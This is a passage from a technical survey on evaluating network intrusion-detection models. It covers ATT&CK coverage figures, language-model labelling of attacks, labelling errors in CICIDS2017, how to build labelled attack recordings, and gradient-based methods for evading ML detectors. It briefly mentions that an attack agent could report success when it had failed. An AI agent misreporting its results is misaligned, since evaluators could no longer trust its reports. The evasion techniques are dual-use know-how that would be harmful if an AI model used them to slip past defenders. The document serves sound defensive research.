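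Version 19 also reorganised the part of ATT&CK that covers industrial control systems. MITRE revoked nine techniques there and replaced them with sub-techniques. Default Credentials, for example, became a sub-technique of Insecure Credentials. Here the revoked entries list their replacements, so software can convert the old labels automatically.

The October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) gives October 13, 2026, as the start date of ATT&CK version 20, which replaces version 19. Version 20's enterprise part has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, compared with 15, 222 and 475 in version 19. The additions include techniques that target or use AI, so evaluators who update from version 19 should check whether ATT&CK now covers anything they had labelled only with ATLAS. Retired labels can also return; version 20 restores a mobile technique that last appeared in version 11.

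Growth in the catalogue changes coverage figures too. A test with attacks from 100 enterprise techniques would cover 52% of the 191 in version 11 but only 44% of the 227 in version 20, even if all 100 were still valid. Evaluators should therefore give the version number with any coverage percentage. They should also store each entry's name and identifier, and keep the original label when they convert it to another version. MITRE publishes a machine-readable list of changes with each release, which makes much of the conversion routine.

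### How well automatic labelling works

Most public intrusion datasets use their creators' own attack names instead of ATT&CK labels, so someone has to map those names to ATT&CK. *An Evaluation Framework for Network IDS/IPS Datasets* (Tory and Hasan, 2025) tested whether language models could do this.

Their software first compares the traffic statistics for each attack type with those of normal traffic. It then writes a short description of which features are high, moderate or low and which protocols and services the attack uses. A language model converts this description into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. It does the same for the text of each ATT&CK technique. For two embeddings u and v, the software calculates the cosine similarity:

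cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A value of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. The software keeps the techniques whose similarity reaches a set threshold.

Tory and Hasan tried 17 models on 14 attack types from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the dataset elShehaby and Matrawy used for their retraining experiment. They took the correct answers from earlier work by Borisenko and colleagues. A match was exact if the model found the primary technique and partial if it found another correct one, and the overall score was the sum of the two. These are the top four models by overall score, plus bge-m3, which tied for the most exact matches. The counts follow from the published percentages:

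| Model | Exact | Partial | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| gte-small-mitre | 3 of 14 (21.43%) | 8 (57.14%) | 11 (78.57%) |
| all-MiniLM-L12-v2 | 4 (28.57%) | 6 (42.86%) | 10 (71.43%) |
| ATTACK-BERT | 6 (42.86%) | 3 (21.43%) | 9 (64.29%) |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 3 (21.43%) | 6 (42.86%) | 9 (64.29%) |
| bge-m3 | 6 (42.86%) | 1 (7.14%) | 7 (50.00%) |

No model found the primary technique for more than six of the 14 attack types. The model with the best overall score, 78.57%, found it for only three, so its score mostly reflects partial matches. Five of the 17 models scored zero.

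Tory and Hasan chose all-MiniLM-L6-v2 as their default because it is small and fast. They report an exact-match rate of 64.3% for it in the text, but their table shows 21.43% exact and 42.86% partial matches, so the 64.3% figure combines the two. The text therefore overstates about threefold how often the model found the primary technique.

They also conclude that models trained on security texts did worse than general-purpose ones. This is true of CySecBERT, SecureBERT and SecBERT, but gte-small-mitre and ATTACK-BERT, two of the strongest models in the comparison, are also specialised. A better explanation may be that several of the weak models learned to predict missing words and had no training in comparing whole sentences.

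The sample of 14 attack types is too small to rank the better models, since one more correct answer raises a score by seven percentage points. If the types were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the top score would run from about 52% to 92%. They also all come from one dataset, and several are variants of denial of service.

The more successful models did better on denial of service than on brute force, the technique in the password-guessing example. This is probably partly because the descriptions contain traffic statistics, while ATT&CK's entry for brute force is about passwords and accounts, which do not appear in a flow record. Someone who knows what the attackers did when the dataset was created has better information than the language model. With only 14 attack types to label, a person could check every suggestion in an afternoon.

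### The Attack Relevance Score

Tory and Hasan used these automatic labels to measure how well a dataset represents the threats to an industry. They first gave every ATT&CK technique a weight for that industry. Their software searched the descriptions of known threat groups for keywords such as "hospital" and "pharma", and counted how often the matching groups used each technique. It then scaled the counts so that the most-used technique had a weight of 1.

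The Attack Relevance Score (ARS) combines these weights with the frequency of each attack type in the dataset:

ARS = Σ f(a)·W(t(a)) / Σ f(a)·W_max

Here f(a) is the share of attack records with label a, t(a) is the technique matched to that label, and W(t(a)) is its weight. These shares exclude normal traffic. An attack type that matches no technique receives a weight of 0.10. Since the highest weight, W_max, is 1, the score is the average weight of the attack records.

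Suppose a dataset contains three attack types:

| Attack type | Industry weight | Share in dataset A | Share in dataset B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Password guessing | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Scanning | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Dataset A scores 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.33. Dataset B scores 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.08 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.254. Both cover the same three techniques. Dataset B scores lower because denial-of-service makes up a larger share of its records, which may only mean that its creators let the flood run longer.

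Deleting attacks can raise the score. A dataset containing only password guessing would score 0.9, although it covers one technique instead of three. The ARS therefore measures how relevant a typical attack record is, and measuring coverage requires a separate count of the relevant techniques in the dataset.

A labelling error can have a larger effect than either change. If the software mislabelled dataset A's denial-of-service records as password guessing, the dataset's score would rise from 0.33 to 0.82. The method also favours errors that raise the score, because the software breaks ties between similar techniques by choosing the one with the higher industry weight.

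The weights also have problems. The pseudocode sets a minimum for each technique's share of recorded uses, equal to 1 divided by the number of techniques. This is also the average share, so the pseudocode treats every technique with below-average use as average, including those that no matching group has ever used. With 200 techniques, if the most common one had 4% of recorded uses, an unused technique would receive a weight of 0.005/0.04 = 0.125. Some keywords are also very broad. The retail list includes "Customer" and "Supply Chain", which could match groups that attack almost any industry.

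Tory and Hasan mention nine datasets in their abstract, but their table of scores has ten:

| Dataset | Healthcare | Finance | Government | Energy | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-UNSW-NB15 (2024) | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| ECU-IoHT (2020) | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| UNSW-NB15 (2015) | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| CIC-IoMT (2024) | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
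| Edge-IoT (2021) | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| CICIDS2018 (2018) | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| ToN-IoT (2020) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| NSL-KDD (2009) | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| CICIoV-24 (2024) | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| CICIDS2017 (2017) | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

No dataset scores above 0.40 for finance, which Tory and Hasan interpret as a gap in the available data. Newer datasets do not always score higher. UNSW-NB15 (2015) outscores CICIoV-24 (2024) in every industry. CICIDS2018 scores more than three times as high as CICIDS2017 for healthcare, although they share many kinds of attack. Differences in the number of records per attack or in the automatic labels could explain much of this.

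The paper is also unclear about what the scores measure. Its formula for the ARS includes frequencies, but its pseudocode leaves them out. The pseudocode adds up the weights of the techniques present in the dataset and divides by the total weight of all the industry's techniques. By that method, datasets A and B would have the same score. Tory and Hasan mix the two versions of the score when they describe 0.168 and 0.107 as coverage of less than 20% of relevant techniques. That description does not follow from the formula, and it is only roughly true of the pseudocode, which adds up weights instead of counting techniques.

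Another of Tory and Hasan's measures, the Temporal Relevance Score, uses CVE publication dates to estimate how current a dataset's attacks are. It multiplies a factor for the dataset's age, 1/(1 + years/2), by an average for its techniques that cannot exceed 1. UNSW-NB15 was ten years old, so its score could be at most 1/6, or about 0.17. Its published score for retail is 0.241, which is above that limit and identical to CICIoV-24's, suggesting a copying error. They cite this figure as evidence that an old dataset can stay relevant, and it helps give UNSW-NB15 the highest combined score in the comparison.

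### Why a covered technique is not a covered threat

Even if all the labels are correct, a coverage chart would mark password guessing (T1110.001) as covered once a model detects one such attack. But attackers can guess passwords quickly or slowly, from one machine or many, and through a remote-login service or a web page, and the model may detect only one of these procedures.

A coverage chart usually marks a technique as covered if the model detects at least one procedure that belongs to it. Protection against the technique would require the model to detect every such procedure. No test can establish this directly, because nobody has a complete list of a technique's procedures. Evasion testing searches for modified attacks that keep their technique label but evade the model. A coverage chart does not show these failures.

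In their case study, Tory and Hasan trained one detector on NSL-KDD and another on CIC-UNSW-NB15, then ran both on live traffic during six kinds of network scan. An ordinary port scan, a slower one with fragmented packets and one using a different protocol all had the same technique label, Active Scanning (T1595), so a coverage chart would have one entry for these three procedures. The detector trained on CIC-UNSW-NB15, the higher-rated dataset, had better detection rates and F1 scores across the six scans. This supports choosing it over NSL-KDD for detecting scans, but two datasets are too few to validate the scoring system. The test also left out malicious files and phishing attachments, which Tory and Hasan had named as important techniques in attacks on finance.

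Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024), in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, examined technique coverage in commercial products. They studied endpoint detection, which monitors individual computers, and compared the rules of three vendors as they stood in October 2022. Analysts had written most of these rules by hand and labelled them with ATT&CK techniques, so the study measures the vendors' claims of coverage and did not test whether the rules work. The percentages refer to the 191 enterprise techniques in version 11:

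| | Carbon Black | Splunk | Elastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules with ATT&CK labels | 867 | 911 | 473 |
| Techniques with at least one rule | 105 (55%) | 100 (52%) | 92 (48%) |
| Techniques covered by high-risk rules alone | Not available | 25% | 26% |

Coverage in Splunk and Elastic fell by about half when Virkud and colleagues counted only rules with a high risk score. Analysts are less likely to follow up alerts from the other rules, so some techniques that count as covered may get little attention. The number of rules per technique also varied widely. Between 10% and 13% of techniques had only one rule, while Carbon Black had 142 for one technique, the misuse of trusted programs to run malicious code.

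None of the three products had a rule for 53 of the techniques. Three researchers read ATT&CK's descriptions of them to find out why. For 21 of them, the available detection methods were ineffective, often because they would cause too many false alarms. Another 13 targeted infrastructure other than the monitored computers, and eight took place on third-party systems, as when an attacker reads about an organisation on social media. A vendor who tried to reach 100% coverage would have to add many poor rules.

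Tests of network models have the same problem. Password guessing against a server produces traffic, but cracking a stolen password file on the attacker's own computer does not, although both are forms of Brute Force. Before calculating coverage, an evaluator should remove techniques that leave no trace in the data the model receives and publish the remaining list. Otherwise a low percentage could reflect a narrow test, a model that receives limited data about the network, or both.

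Virkud and colleagues also checked whether vendors used the same labels for the same threats. They found 37 threats, such as malware families, vulnerabilities and attacker groups, that were named in the rules of at least two products. For 19 of them, no two products shared a technique, and the products agreed completely on only one threat. Some of this disagreement is understandable, because a group such as FIN7 does many different things and each vendor may detect different ones.

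That explanation does not work for rules that detect the same behaviour. Elastic and Splunk had nearly identical rules for suspicious use of a program that looks up internet addresses. Elastic labelled its rule Command and Control (communication with a compromised machine), while Splunk chose Exfiltration (theft of data). For CVE-2021-4034, the pkexec flaw, Carbon Black chose Abuse Elevation Control Mechanism (T1548), Splunk chose Exploitation for Privilege Escalation (T1068), and Elastic chose T1068 and a third technique. Virkud and colleagues considered both T1548 and T1068 valid descriptions of the flaw.

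A MITRE staff member told them that this variety might not be a problem and could even be a good thing. That is reasonable when an analyst uses the label to understand an alert, since different labels may point to different aspects of the attack. In a coverage count, however, two evaluators could run the same attacks and report different techniques as covered. Having two people label each attack separately, and publishing how often they agree, would show how much the count depends on judgement.

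MITRE advises against treating ATT&CK as a checklist, but a cyber-risk company told Virkud and colleagues that its customers often read 90% coverage as "90% secure". To discourage that reading, an evaluator can list the procedures tested under each technique. For the password-guessing example, the entry under T1110.001 would be 600 guesses against one account through a remote-login service, at one per second and at one every two minutes. A reader could then see that the test did not include guessing through a web page or from several machines.

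## Obtaining real attacks to modify

A label such as Password Guessing (T1110.001) is only useful if the recording behind it contains password guessing. Evaluators can get base attacks by downloading a public dataset, by reproducing a catalogued attack in a laboratory, or by adversary emulation, which means carrying out the documented behaviour of a known attacker in a controlled environment. Recordings of real intrusions would be better in some ways, but they contain private data and organisations rarely share them. All three sources therefore involve some staging:

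| Source | What is realistic | What is staged | How the creators record ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public dataset | Usually real packets or logs from real attack tools | The users, the network and the attack schedule | Labels on each record, often based on addresses and times |
| Laboratory reproduction | The vulnerable product and the effect on it | The surrounding network, normal activity and the attacker's choices | A log of each run, with proof that the attack worked |
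| Adversary emulation | The techniques and, where reports give it, their order | The victim, the timing and any steps the reports leave out | A log of each step, mapped to ATT&CK |

The sources overlap because most public datasets began as laboratory exercises run by others. Downloading one saves an evaluator months of work, but the evaluator cannot observe the attacks as they run.

### The DARPA recordings

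In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory recorded simulated traffic and attacks to evaluate intrusion-detection systems for DARPA, the US military's research agency. *Extending the DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluations* (Haines, Rossey and Lippmann, 2001) describes the background traffic and the attacks as realistic. In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), McHugh found little published evidence that they were. The laboratory said the traffic resembled that of Air Force bases, but did not publish the measurements behind the comparison or show that detectors would raise similar numbers of false alarms on real traffic.

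McHugh calculated average data rates of 9 to 51 kilobits per second on four of the training days. The simulated base supposedly had hundreds of workstations, but about 100 workstations at Portland State University averaged about 500 kilobits per second. Real networks also carry a lot of harmless but odd traffic, such as packet storms from badly written software, and he found no sign that the laboratory had included any.

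A background that is too clean makes evasion look harder than it is. Because it causes few false alarms, the evaluator can set a lower threshold than operators could tolerate on a real network, and the model catches modified attacks that it would miss in deployment.

The attacks were also oddly distributed. The laboratory used 114 attacks in which an ordinary user gained administrator rights but only 64 probes, although probes were by far the most commonly reported attack at the time. In the test data, 45 attacks targeted one machine and another 40 targeted two others, so a detector could have done well by watching only those three machines.

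McHugh's objection to the laboratory's attack categories also applies to ATT&CK labels. The categories described the attacker's aim, such as denial of service, but two denial-of-service attacks may have almost nothing in common in the network data. He suggested grouping attacks by the network protocol they use or by whether they need a completed connection. An evaluator could record these properties alongside the ATT&CK technique.

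### A flow-extraction error in CICIDS2017

The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity created CICIDS2017 to avoid the faults of older datasets. It contains about 2.8 million flows in 15 classes, one benign and 14 malicious. *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, 2021) reports errors in how the dataset's creators generated the attacks, built the flows and assigned the labels.

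The most widespread error was that CICFlowMeter, the software that converted the packets into flows, ended TCP flows too early. Under TCP, the protocol that carries most web and file traffic, each side sends a packet with a FIN flag when it has no more data to send, and the connection closes only after both sides have done so. CICFlowMeter ended the flow at the first FIN and treated the remaining packets, usually an acknowledgement and the second FIN, as a new flow.

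These leftover flows received the same label as the connection they came from. A password-guessing connection therefore became two malicious records, one containing the login attempt and one containing two packets and no attack. Engelen and colleagues call the leftovers "TCP appendices" and found that they made up 25.9% of the dataset, or about 730,000 flows. When the researchers corrected the software, the number of flows from FTP-Patator, a password-guessing tool, fell from 7,934 to 3,984.

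Ordinary performance figures did not reveal the problem. A random forest had an F1 score of 0.99 on the FTP-Patator class before the correction and 1.00 afterwards. The attack classes were easy to recognise because they differed in features such as header length. These differences came from the tools the dataset's creators had used and were unrelated to the harm the attacks were meant to do. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a model relies on a feature that predicts the label in one dataset but has no real connection with the attack.

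Appendices can make the evasion rate in an adversarial test too high or too low. Suppose a model detects 1,000 password-guessing records, of which 500 contain login attempts and 500 are appendices. After the records are modified, it misses 50 of the real attempts and 400 of the appendices. The evaluator would report an evasion rate of 45%, although the rate for actual password guessing is 10%. If the appendices had been harder to disguise than the real attempts, the reported rate would have been too low. Checking the modified records cannot turn the appendices into valid attacks, because they were harmless before modification.

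The error also caused some attacks to be labeled benign. When an appendix timed out, CICFlowMeter sometimes swapped the source and destination of the next flow. The labels depended on which machine was the source, so a reversed attack flow could lose its malicious label.

### Attempts labelled as attacks

CICIDS2017 labels a flow as malicious if it passed between an attacker and a victim during a set period, regardless of what the flow contained. Engelen and colleagues found many such flows in which the attacker had opened a connection, or tried to, but had sent no data. They relabelled these as "attempted", except for port scans, which need no data to work.

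The table shows how many flows remained in six classes after each correction, and the F1 scores of a random forest on the original and final versions:

| Class | Original flows | After repairing the flows | After removing attempts | F1, original | F1, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTP-Patator | 7,934 | 3,984 | 3,973 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Web brute force | 1,507 | 1,365 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Web cross-site scripting | 652 | 679 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
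| Botnet | 1,956 | 2,208 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| DoS Slowhttptest | 5,499 | 5,109 | 1,742 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| DoS Hulk | 230,124 | 159,048 | 158,469 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Overall accuracy was 0.99 on every version of the dataset because the largest classes dominate the average, but the smaller classes changed a great deal. Only a tenth of the web brute-force flows contained an attack. Only 27 cross-site scripting flows remained, so a 25% test set would contain about seven, too few for a meaningful evasion rate.

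Engelen and colleagues appear to misreport the number of attempted flows in the final dataset. They list 447,362, but the attack classes lost only 9,103 flows at that step, and 447,362 is exactly the number of benign flows that disappeared during the earlier repair.

An attempted flow can still be useful. In the Slowhttptest recordings, many connections failed because the attack had already brought the server down. A detector that analyzes many connections together could reasonably use those failures as evidence of the attack. But a failed connection is a poor base attack for a model that classifies each flow separately, which was the kind Engelen and colleagues had in mind.

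Finding data in a flow does not prove that the attack worked. The DoS Hulk tool was supposed to tie up a web server by holding connections open, but the version used for CICIDS2017 asked the server to close them. Engelen and colleagues concluded that the attack was ineffective. It still accounts for 158,469 flows in the corrected dataset, and the random forest detects it almost perfectly. An evaluator who modifies these flows cannot test whether the changes preserve the attack's effect, because the original attack did not work.

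They also found flow-construction errors in the successor, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which elShehaby and Matrawy used for their retraining experiment and Tory and Hasan used for their labelling test. Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022) reviewed both datasets in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, and their published *CNS2022 Code* relabels them after a corrected version of CICFlowMeter has processed the traffic. Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024) manually analysed seven highly cited datasets in *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*. They argue that creators' design decisions are rarely audited because network data are hard to examine.

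Such repairs are possible only because the original packets are still available. According to *CIC IDS2017*, an entry in the dataset catalogue of the German research group FKIE-CAD, the dataset comes as packet captures, as flows, and as features without information such as IP addresses. An evaluator who starts from the features will struggle to trace a suspicious row back to its conversation, so the packet captures are the better starting point even for a test in feature space.

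### From a catalogue entry to a labelled recording

Evaluators who make their own recordings can avoid many of these faults. The procedure is similar for a CVE entry and an ATT&CK technique, but a technique requires more decisions because it does not name a product. Take CVE-2021-4034, the pkexec flaw described earlier, and the example of password guessing against a server:

1. The evaluator writes down what would count as success. For the pkexec flaw, an ordinary user must end up with administrator rights. For password guessing, the evaluator has to choose between two conditions: that the guesses reach the login service, or that one of them works.
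2. The evaluator installs an affected version of the product on a virtual machine, in a network with no connection to the internet or to working systems. All the machines take their time from the same clock. A saved copy of the whole setup makes it possible to repeat the attack from the same starting point.
3. Normal activity starts before the attack and continues throughout it. Otherwise, a model could learn to treat any activity as malicious.
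4. The evaluator runs the attack and logs the start and end of each step, along with the machine and account involved.
5. The evaluator checks the success condition on the target itself, for example by testing whether the account can now open a file reserved for administrators. A success message from the attack tool is weaker evidence. Running the same attack against a patched machine provides a useful comparison, since it should fail there.
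6. Throughout the run, software captures the raw data. The pkexec attack takes place entirely on one computer, so a network recording may contain nothing to label and the evaluator needs host logs. Password guessing leaves traces in both the traffic and the server's login log.
7. The evaluator labels the records by time and host, then checks those labels against other evidence.

The last step matters because time and host are not always enough. Suppose computer A guesses passwords on server B from 14:00 to 14:10, while its user carries on working:

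| Event | Label by time alone | Label by time and host | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A submits a password to B at 14:03 | Attack | Attack | Attack |
| B refuses a connection from A at 14:05 | Attack | Attack | Attempted |
| A's backup program copies a file to B at 14:06 | Attack | Attack | Benign |
| Computer C opens a file on B at 14:07 | Attack | Benign | Benign |

Of the first three events, only the first appears in the server's login log as a password attempt, so the evaluator can use the log to tell them apart. If the evaluator instead took labels from a security product's alerts, any step the product missed would be labelled benign, and a model would be penalised for detecting it.

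One successful run of an attack is rarely enough. Engelen and colleagues could not tell whether the attack tools' settings had been varied in CICIDS2017, and warned that a model trained on one configuration may fail on another. They recommend using several tools and configurations for each kind of attack. For an adversarial test, running these variants also shows how much an attack's features differ before anyone tries to disguise it.

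### CREMEv3

Yudha, Lin and colleagues automated much of this procedure to create CREMEv3 (*A Scalable Multi-Datasource IDS Dataset with Technique and Lifecycle Labels*, 2025). Their system runs on 12 virtual machines, which act as attackers, ordinary clients and servers, and collect the data. A configuration file describes each attack scenario as a sequence of ATT&CK techniques. As the scenario runs, the controller logs when each technique starts and stops, while other software records network traffic, system logs and accounting data (statistics about activity on the host).

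Each record has one label for the technique and another for the scenario, which Yudha and colleagues call the lifecycle. In one scenario, the attacker scans a server running the file-transfer program ProFTPD 1.3.5, and the system checks whether the server is exploitable. If it is, the attacker breaks in, secures lasting access and gains higher privileges. If not, the run ends early and the failed attempt stays in the recording. This improves on CICIDS2017, provided that evaluators look up the outcome of each run before choosing base attacks, because the scenario label describes the attacker's goal, which the run may not have reached.

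Yudha and colleagues describe the labelling only in terms of time windows. Their ordinary clients are active during the attacks, so the labels would also need to account for hosts, as in the example of computer C.

They trained eight classifiers to identify the labels. Feature selection raised the average F1 score from 0.65 to 0.96 for techniques and from 0.54 to 0.83 for scenarios. They interpret these scores as evidence of a learnable, high-quality dataset, but a model can also score well by learning shortcuts, as the appendices in CICIDS2017 show. They say they have not yet tested how well models trained on CREMEv3 work on real traffic.

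Yudha and colleagues report a class imbalance ratio of about 0.1, but they define the ratio as the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest, which can't be less than 1. They may have inverted the fraction, in which case the largest class is about ten times the size of the smallest. They don't report the number of records or scenarios, so an evaluator can't tell from the paper how many separate base attacks the dataset offers.

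### Emulating a known attacker

Adversary emulation starts from reports about a particular group and tries to reproduce a whole intrusion. MITRE does this in its ATT&CK Evaluations, which test security products volunteered by vendors. Trifiletti describes how staff prepare a round in *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*. Analysts choose a group, study threat reports, malware samples and alerts, and turn the group's methods into an intrusion scenario mapped to ATT&CK. Developers then write custom tools, build a victim network and work out how to compromise it from start to finish. Detection engineers examine the traces and decide what a product should be able to detect.

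For the 2025 round, MITRE (2025) emulated two groups. Scattered Spider is a criminal group known for deceiving employees, getting around multi-factor authentication and exploiting cloud systems. Mustang Panda is a Chinese state-sponsored espionage group that uses custom malware to stay in a network for a long time. This was the first round to include attacks on cloud infrastructure and the Reconnaissance tactic. Eleven vendors took part, and MITRE published their results without ranking them.

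The infrastructure notes from ATT&CK Evaluations list 14 virtual machines for the detection tests, 11 in a simulated office network and three in the cloud. The protection tests, in which products try to block the attacker, used a separate network of 12 machines. Separate networks make sense because a product that blocked an early step would prevent the later ones. The staff also used dedicated machines to check the victim networks, and participants could not access the attackers' machines.

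Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* describes the network as realistic and complex, with more computers and subnets than before. It is still tiny compared with the networks of the organisations these groups attack. The choice of steps may matter more than the network's size. Trifiletti writes that the staff design each step to trigger activity that security teams can monitor and investigate. This is sensible for a product test, but a real intruder tries to leave as little evidence as possible. Threat reports introduce a similar bias, because they contain only the behaviour that investigators noticed. Emulated base attacks may therefore be easier to detect than the intrusions they imitate.

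The vendors' scores are weak evidence of how a product would handle modified attacks. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025) reports that several vendors advertised 100% detection or protection in particular categories. Forrester analyst Allie Mellen warned after the previous round that such claims could rest on selected results or unrealistic product settings. Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne withdrew from the 2025 round, saying they had decided to use their resources elsewhere.

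MITRE's accounts of the exercise describe emulating known behaviour and do not mention searching for changes that would fool a product's model. The exercise can still supply base attacks for such a search. ATT&CK Evaluations publishes its test network's configuration under an open licence, so an evaluator with the skills and budget could rebuild the network and make new recordings.

*Windows-APT 2025 Dataset* (Mozaffari, Yazdinejad and Dehghantanha, 2026) provides ready-to-use attack recordings. APT stands for advanced persistent threat, a skilled attacker who stays in a network for a long time. The researchers took 36 scenarios from ATT&CK's profiles of APT groups and ran them on Windows 10 with Caldera, MITRE's emulation software. The monitoring tools Wazuh and Sysmon captured host and network activity, producing about 102,000 log records in 19 files, mapped to ATT&CK techniques.

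Mozaffari and colleagues fairly describe the scenarios as "APT-inspired". A profile lists the techniques a group has used, often in different intrusions, so researchers have to choose an order and fill in the gaps. Each scenario produced an average of about 2,800 records, but an evaluator testing whether a whole intrusion can go unnoticed has only 36 base attacks. If records from the same scenario appear in both training and test data, the model may recognise the scenario instead of the technique.

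### Automated attack chains and language-model agents

In *Building Next-Generation Datasets for Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, presented in February 2026 at a workshop of the security conference NDSS, Cai, Wang and colleagues automated the planning as well. Provenance-based detectors turn host activity into a graph whose nodes are objects such as processes and files, and whose links are events such as a process reading a file. A suspicious chain of events can stand out in the graph even if each event looks ordinary.

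The attacks came from AURORA, a system that stores each attack action with its preconditions and effects. A planner links one action to another when the first action's effects meet the second's preconditions, so an action that needs a stolen password can follow one that obtains it. Cai and colleagues used two of these chains to make two datasets, ProvAttack1 and ProvAttack2, with the same benign activity in both. They call the data "large-scale" in the abstract and "small-scale" later. The second description is more accurate because each recording contains one short attack.

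They labelled only the nodes that took a direct part in the attack, using the files that define each chain. The recall figures imply 20 malicious nodes in ProvAttack1 and 44 in ProvAttack2. Eight detectors, all with default settings, produced these results:

| Detector | ProvAttack1: malicious nodes found (of 20) | False alarms | ProvAttack2: malicious nodes found (of 44) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
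| ThreaTrace | 20 | 88,235 | 44 | 13,202 |
| MAGIC | 20 | 24,843 | 42 | 2,074 |
| Flash | 11 | 55,080 | 15 | 5,632 |
| NodLink | 1 | 9,219 | 13 | 1,306 |
| Orthrus | 0 | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| Kairos, R-CAID and Velox (each) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of these detectors are unsuitable for an evasion test on this data. The evasion rate is undefined for the three detectors that found nothing. ThreaTrace found every malicious node but raised 88,235 false alarms, too many to investigate, and at a usable threshold it might miss even the unmodified attacks. Cai and colleagues suggest that tuning the detectors and training them on more varied benign activity could help. The narrow labels may also add to the false alarms, since files that the attack affected only indirectly are labeled benign.

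The detailed labels could support better measurements than these. Cai and colleagues propose giving more credit for detecting nodes early in an attack, when defenders can still limit the damage. They also propose counting a technique as covered only if the detector's precision or recall for it reaches a chosen threshold. With a recall threshold of 0.8, a detector with recall of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.10 on three techniques would cover two of them. This is stricter than a chart that counts a technique as covered after a single detection. They have not yet applied either measure to their data.

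These recordings made limited use of language models. Cai and colleagues generated the benign activity with human volunteers and a computer-using agent, a language model that operates a desktop. The agent browsed the web and used office software. Yudha and colleagues mention a method that uses a language model to extract attack scenarios from written accounts of hacking competitions, but CREMEv3 used predefined scenarios.

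If an agent fails at an attack, the malicious label on the recording may be wrong, whereas a failed office task is still correctly labelled benign. Cai and colleagues took their attack labels from the planned chain and do not report a separate check that every step had its intended effect, so some labels may be wrong even though the attacks were scripted. An agent that chose its own steps would need closer checking, because it could depart from the plan or report success when it had failed. The evaluator would have to log every action and test the success condition on the target, as in a manual reproduction.

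All these recordings contain unmodified attacks. Cai and colleagues know of no dataset with real recordings of attacks modified to evade a provenance-based detector. Researchers have instead edited existing datasets to simulate the traces such attacks would leave.

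## Generating adversarial feature vectors

The quickest way to modify a recorded attack is to edit the list of numbers the model receives. Researchers can do this for thousands of records in minutes, without a network, using methods that mostly come from image research. Keeping the edited list consistent is difficult, and turning it back into packets is a separate problem.

### One-step and iterative gradient methods

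The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every feature at once. It computes the gradient of the malicious score s(x), keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves each feature by the same amount, ε, in the direction that lowers the score:

x′ = x − ε·sign(∇s(x))

Suppose the gradient is 0.8 for duration, −0.1 for mean packet size and 0.02 for a feature that equals 1 when the flow uses TCP. With ε = 0.1, the duration falls by 0.1, the mean packet size rises by 0.1 and the TCP feature falls from 1 to 0.9. The TCP feature barely affects the score, but it changes by as much as the others and takes a value no real flow could have.

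Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single step with many smaller ones of size α and recalculates the gradient each time:

x_(k+1) = Π[x_k − α·sign(∇s(x_k))]

If a feature has moved more than ε from its original value, the operation Π moves it back to that limit. PGD usually finds lower scores than FGSM because it can follow a curved boundary. The basic iterative method (BIM) is nearly the same as PGD, but it starts from the original record, while PGD often starts from a random point nearby.

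In *NetDiffuser*, Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues (2026) used ε = 0.3 for both FGSM and PGD, with 40 PGD steps of 0.01. On features rescaled from 0 to 1, an attack can then change each feature by up to 30% of its range. If the longest flow in a dataset lasted 120 seconds, an attack could lengthen or shorten any flow by up to 36 seconds.

### Methods that look for small changes

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) is designed to change as few features as possible. It calculates how each feature affects the score of every class, then finds features it can change to raise the benign score and lower the combined score of the other classes. It changes the most influential ones, recalculates, and repeats until the model classifies the input as benign or the number of changed features reaches a limit.

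The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the shortest distance to a benign verdict. In a common version for two classes, it solves:

minimise ‖d‖² + c·max(0, z_mal(x + d) − z_ben(x + d))

Here z_mal and z_ben are the model's raw scores for the malicious and benign classes. The second term is positive as long as the malicious score is higher, and the constant c weights this term against the size of the change. The attack tries different values of c to find the smallest change that works. PGD instead fixes the largest permitted change and lowers the score as far as it can.

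A record that barely crosses one model's decision boundary may still fall on the malicious side of another's. This may be why JSMA and one version of the Carlini-Wagner attack had the lowest median success rates in Alatawi's transfer experiment.

### The constraints on a flow record

None of these methods, in its original form, checks whether the result could describe a flow. A valid record has to meet several kinds of constraint:

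| Constraint | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Value range | 10 packets | −3 packets, or 10.4 packets |
| One-hot category | TCP 1, UDP 0, ICMP 0 | TCP 0.9, UDP 0.1, ICMP 0.1 |
| Protocol and service | The file-transfer service TFTP over UDP | TFTP over TCP |
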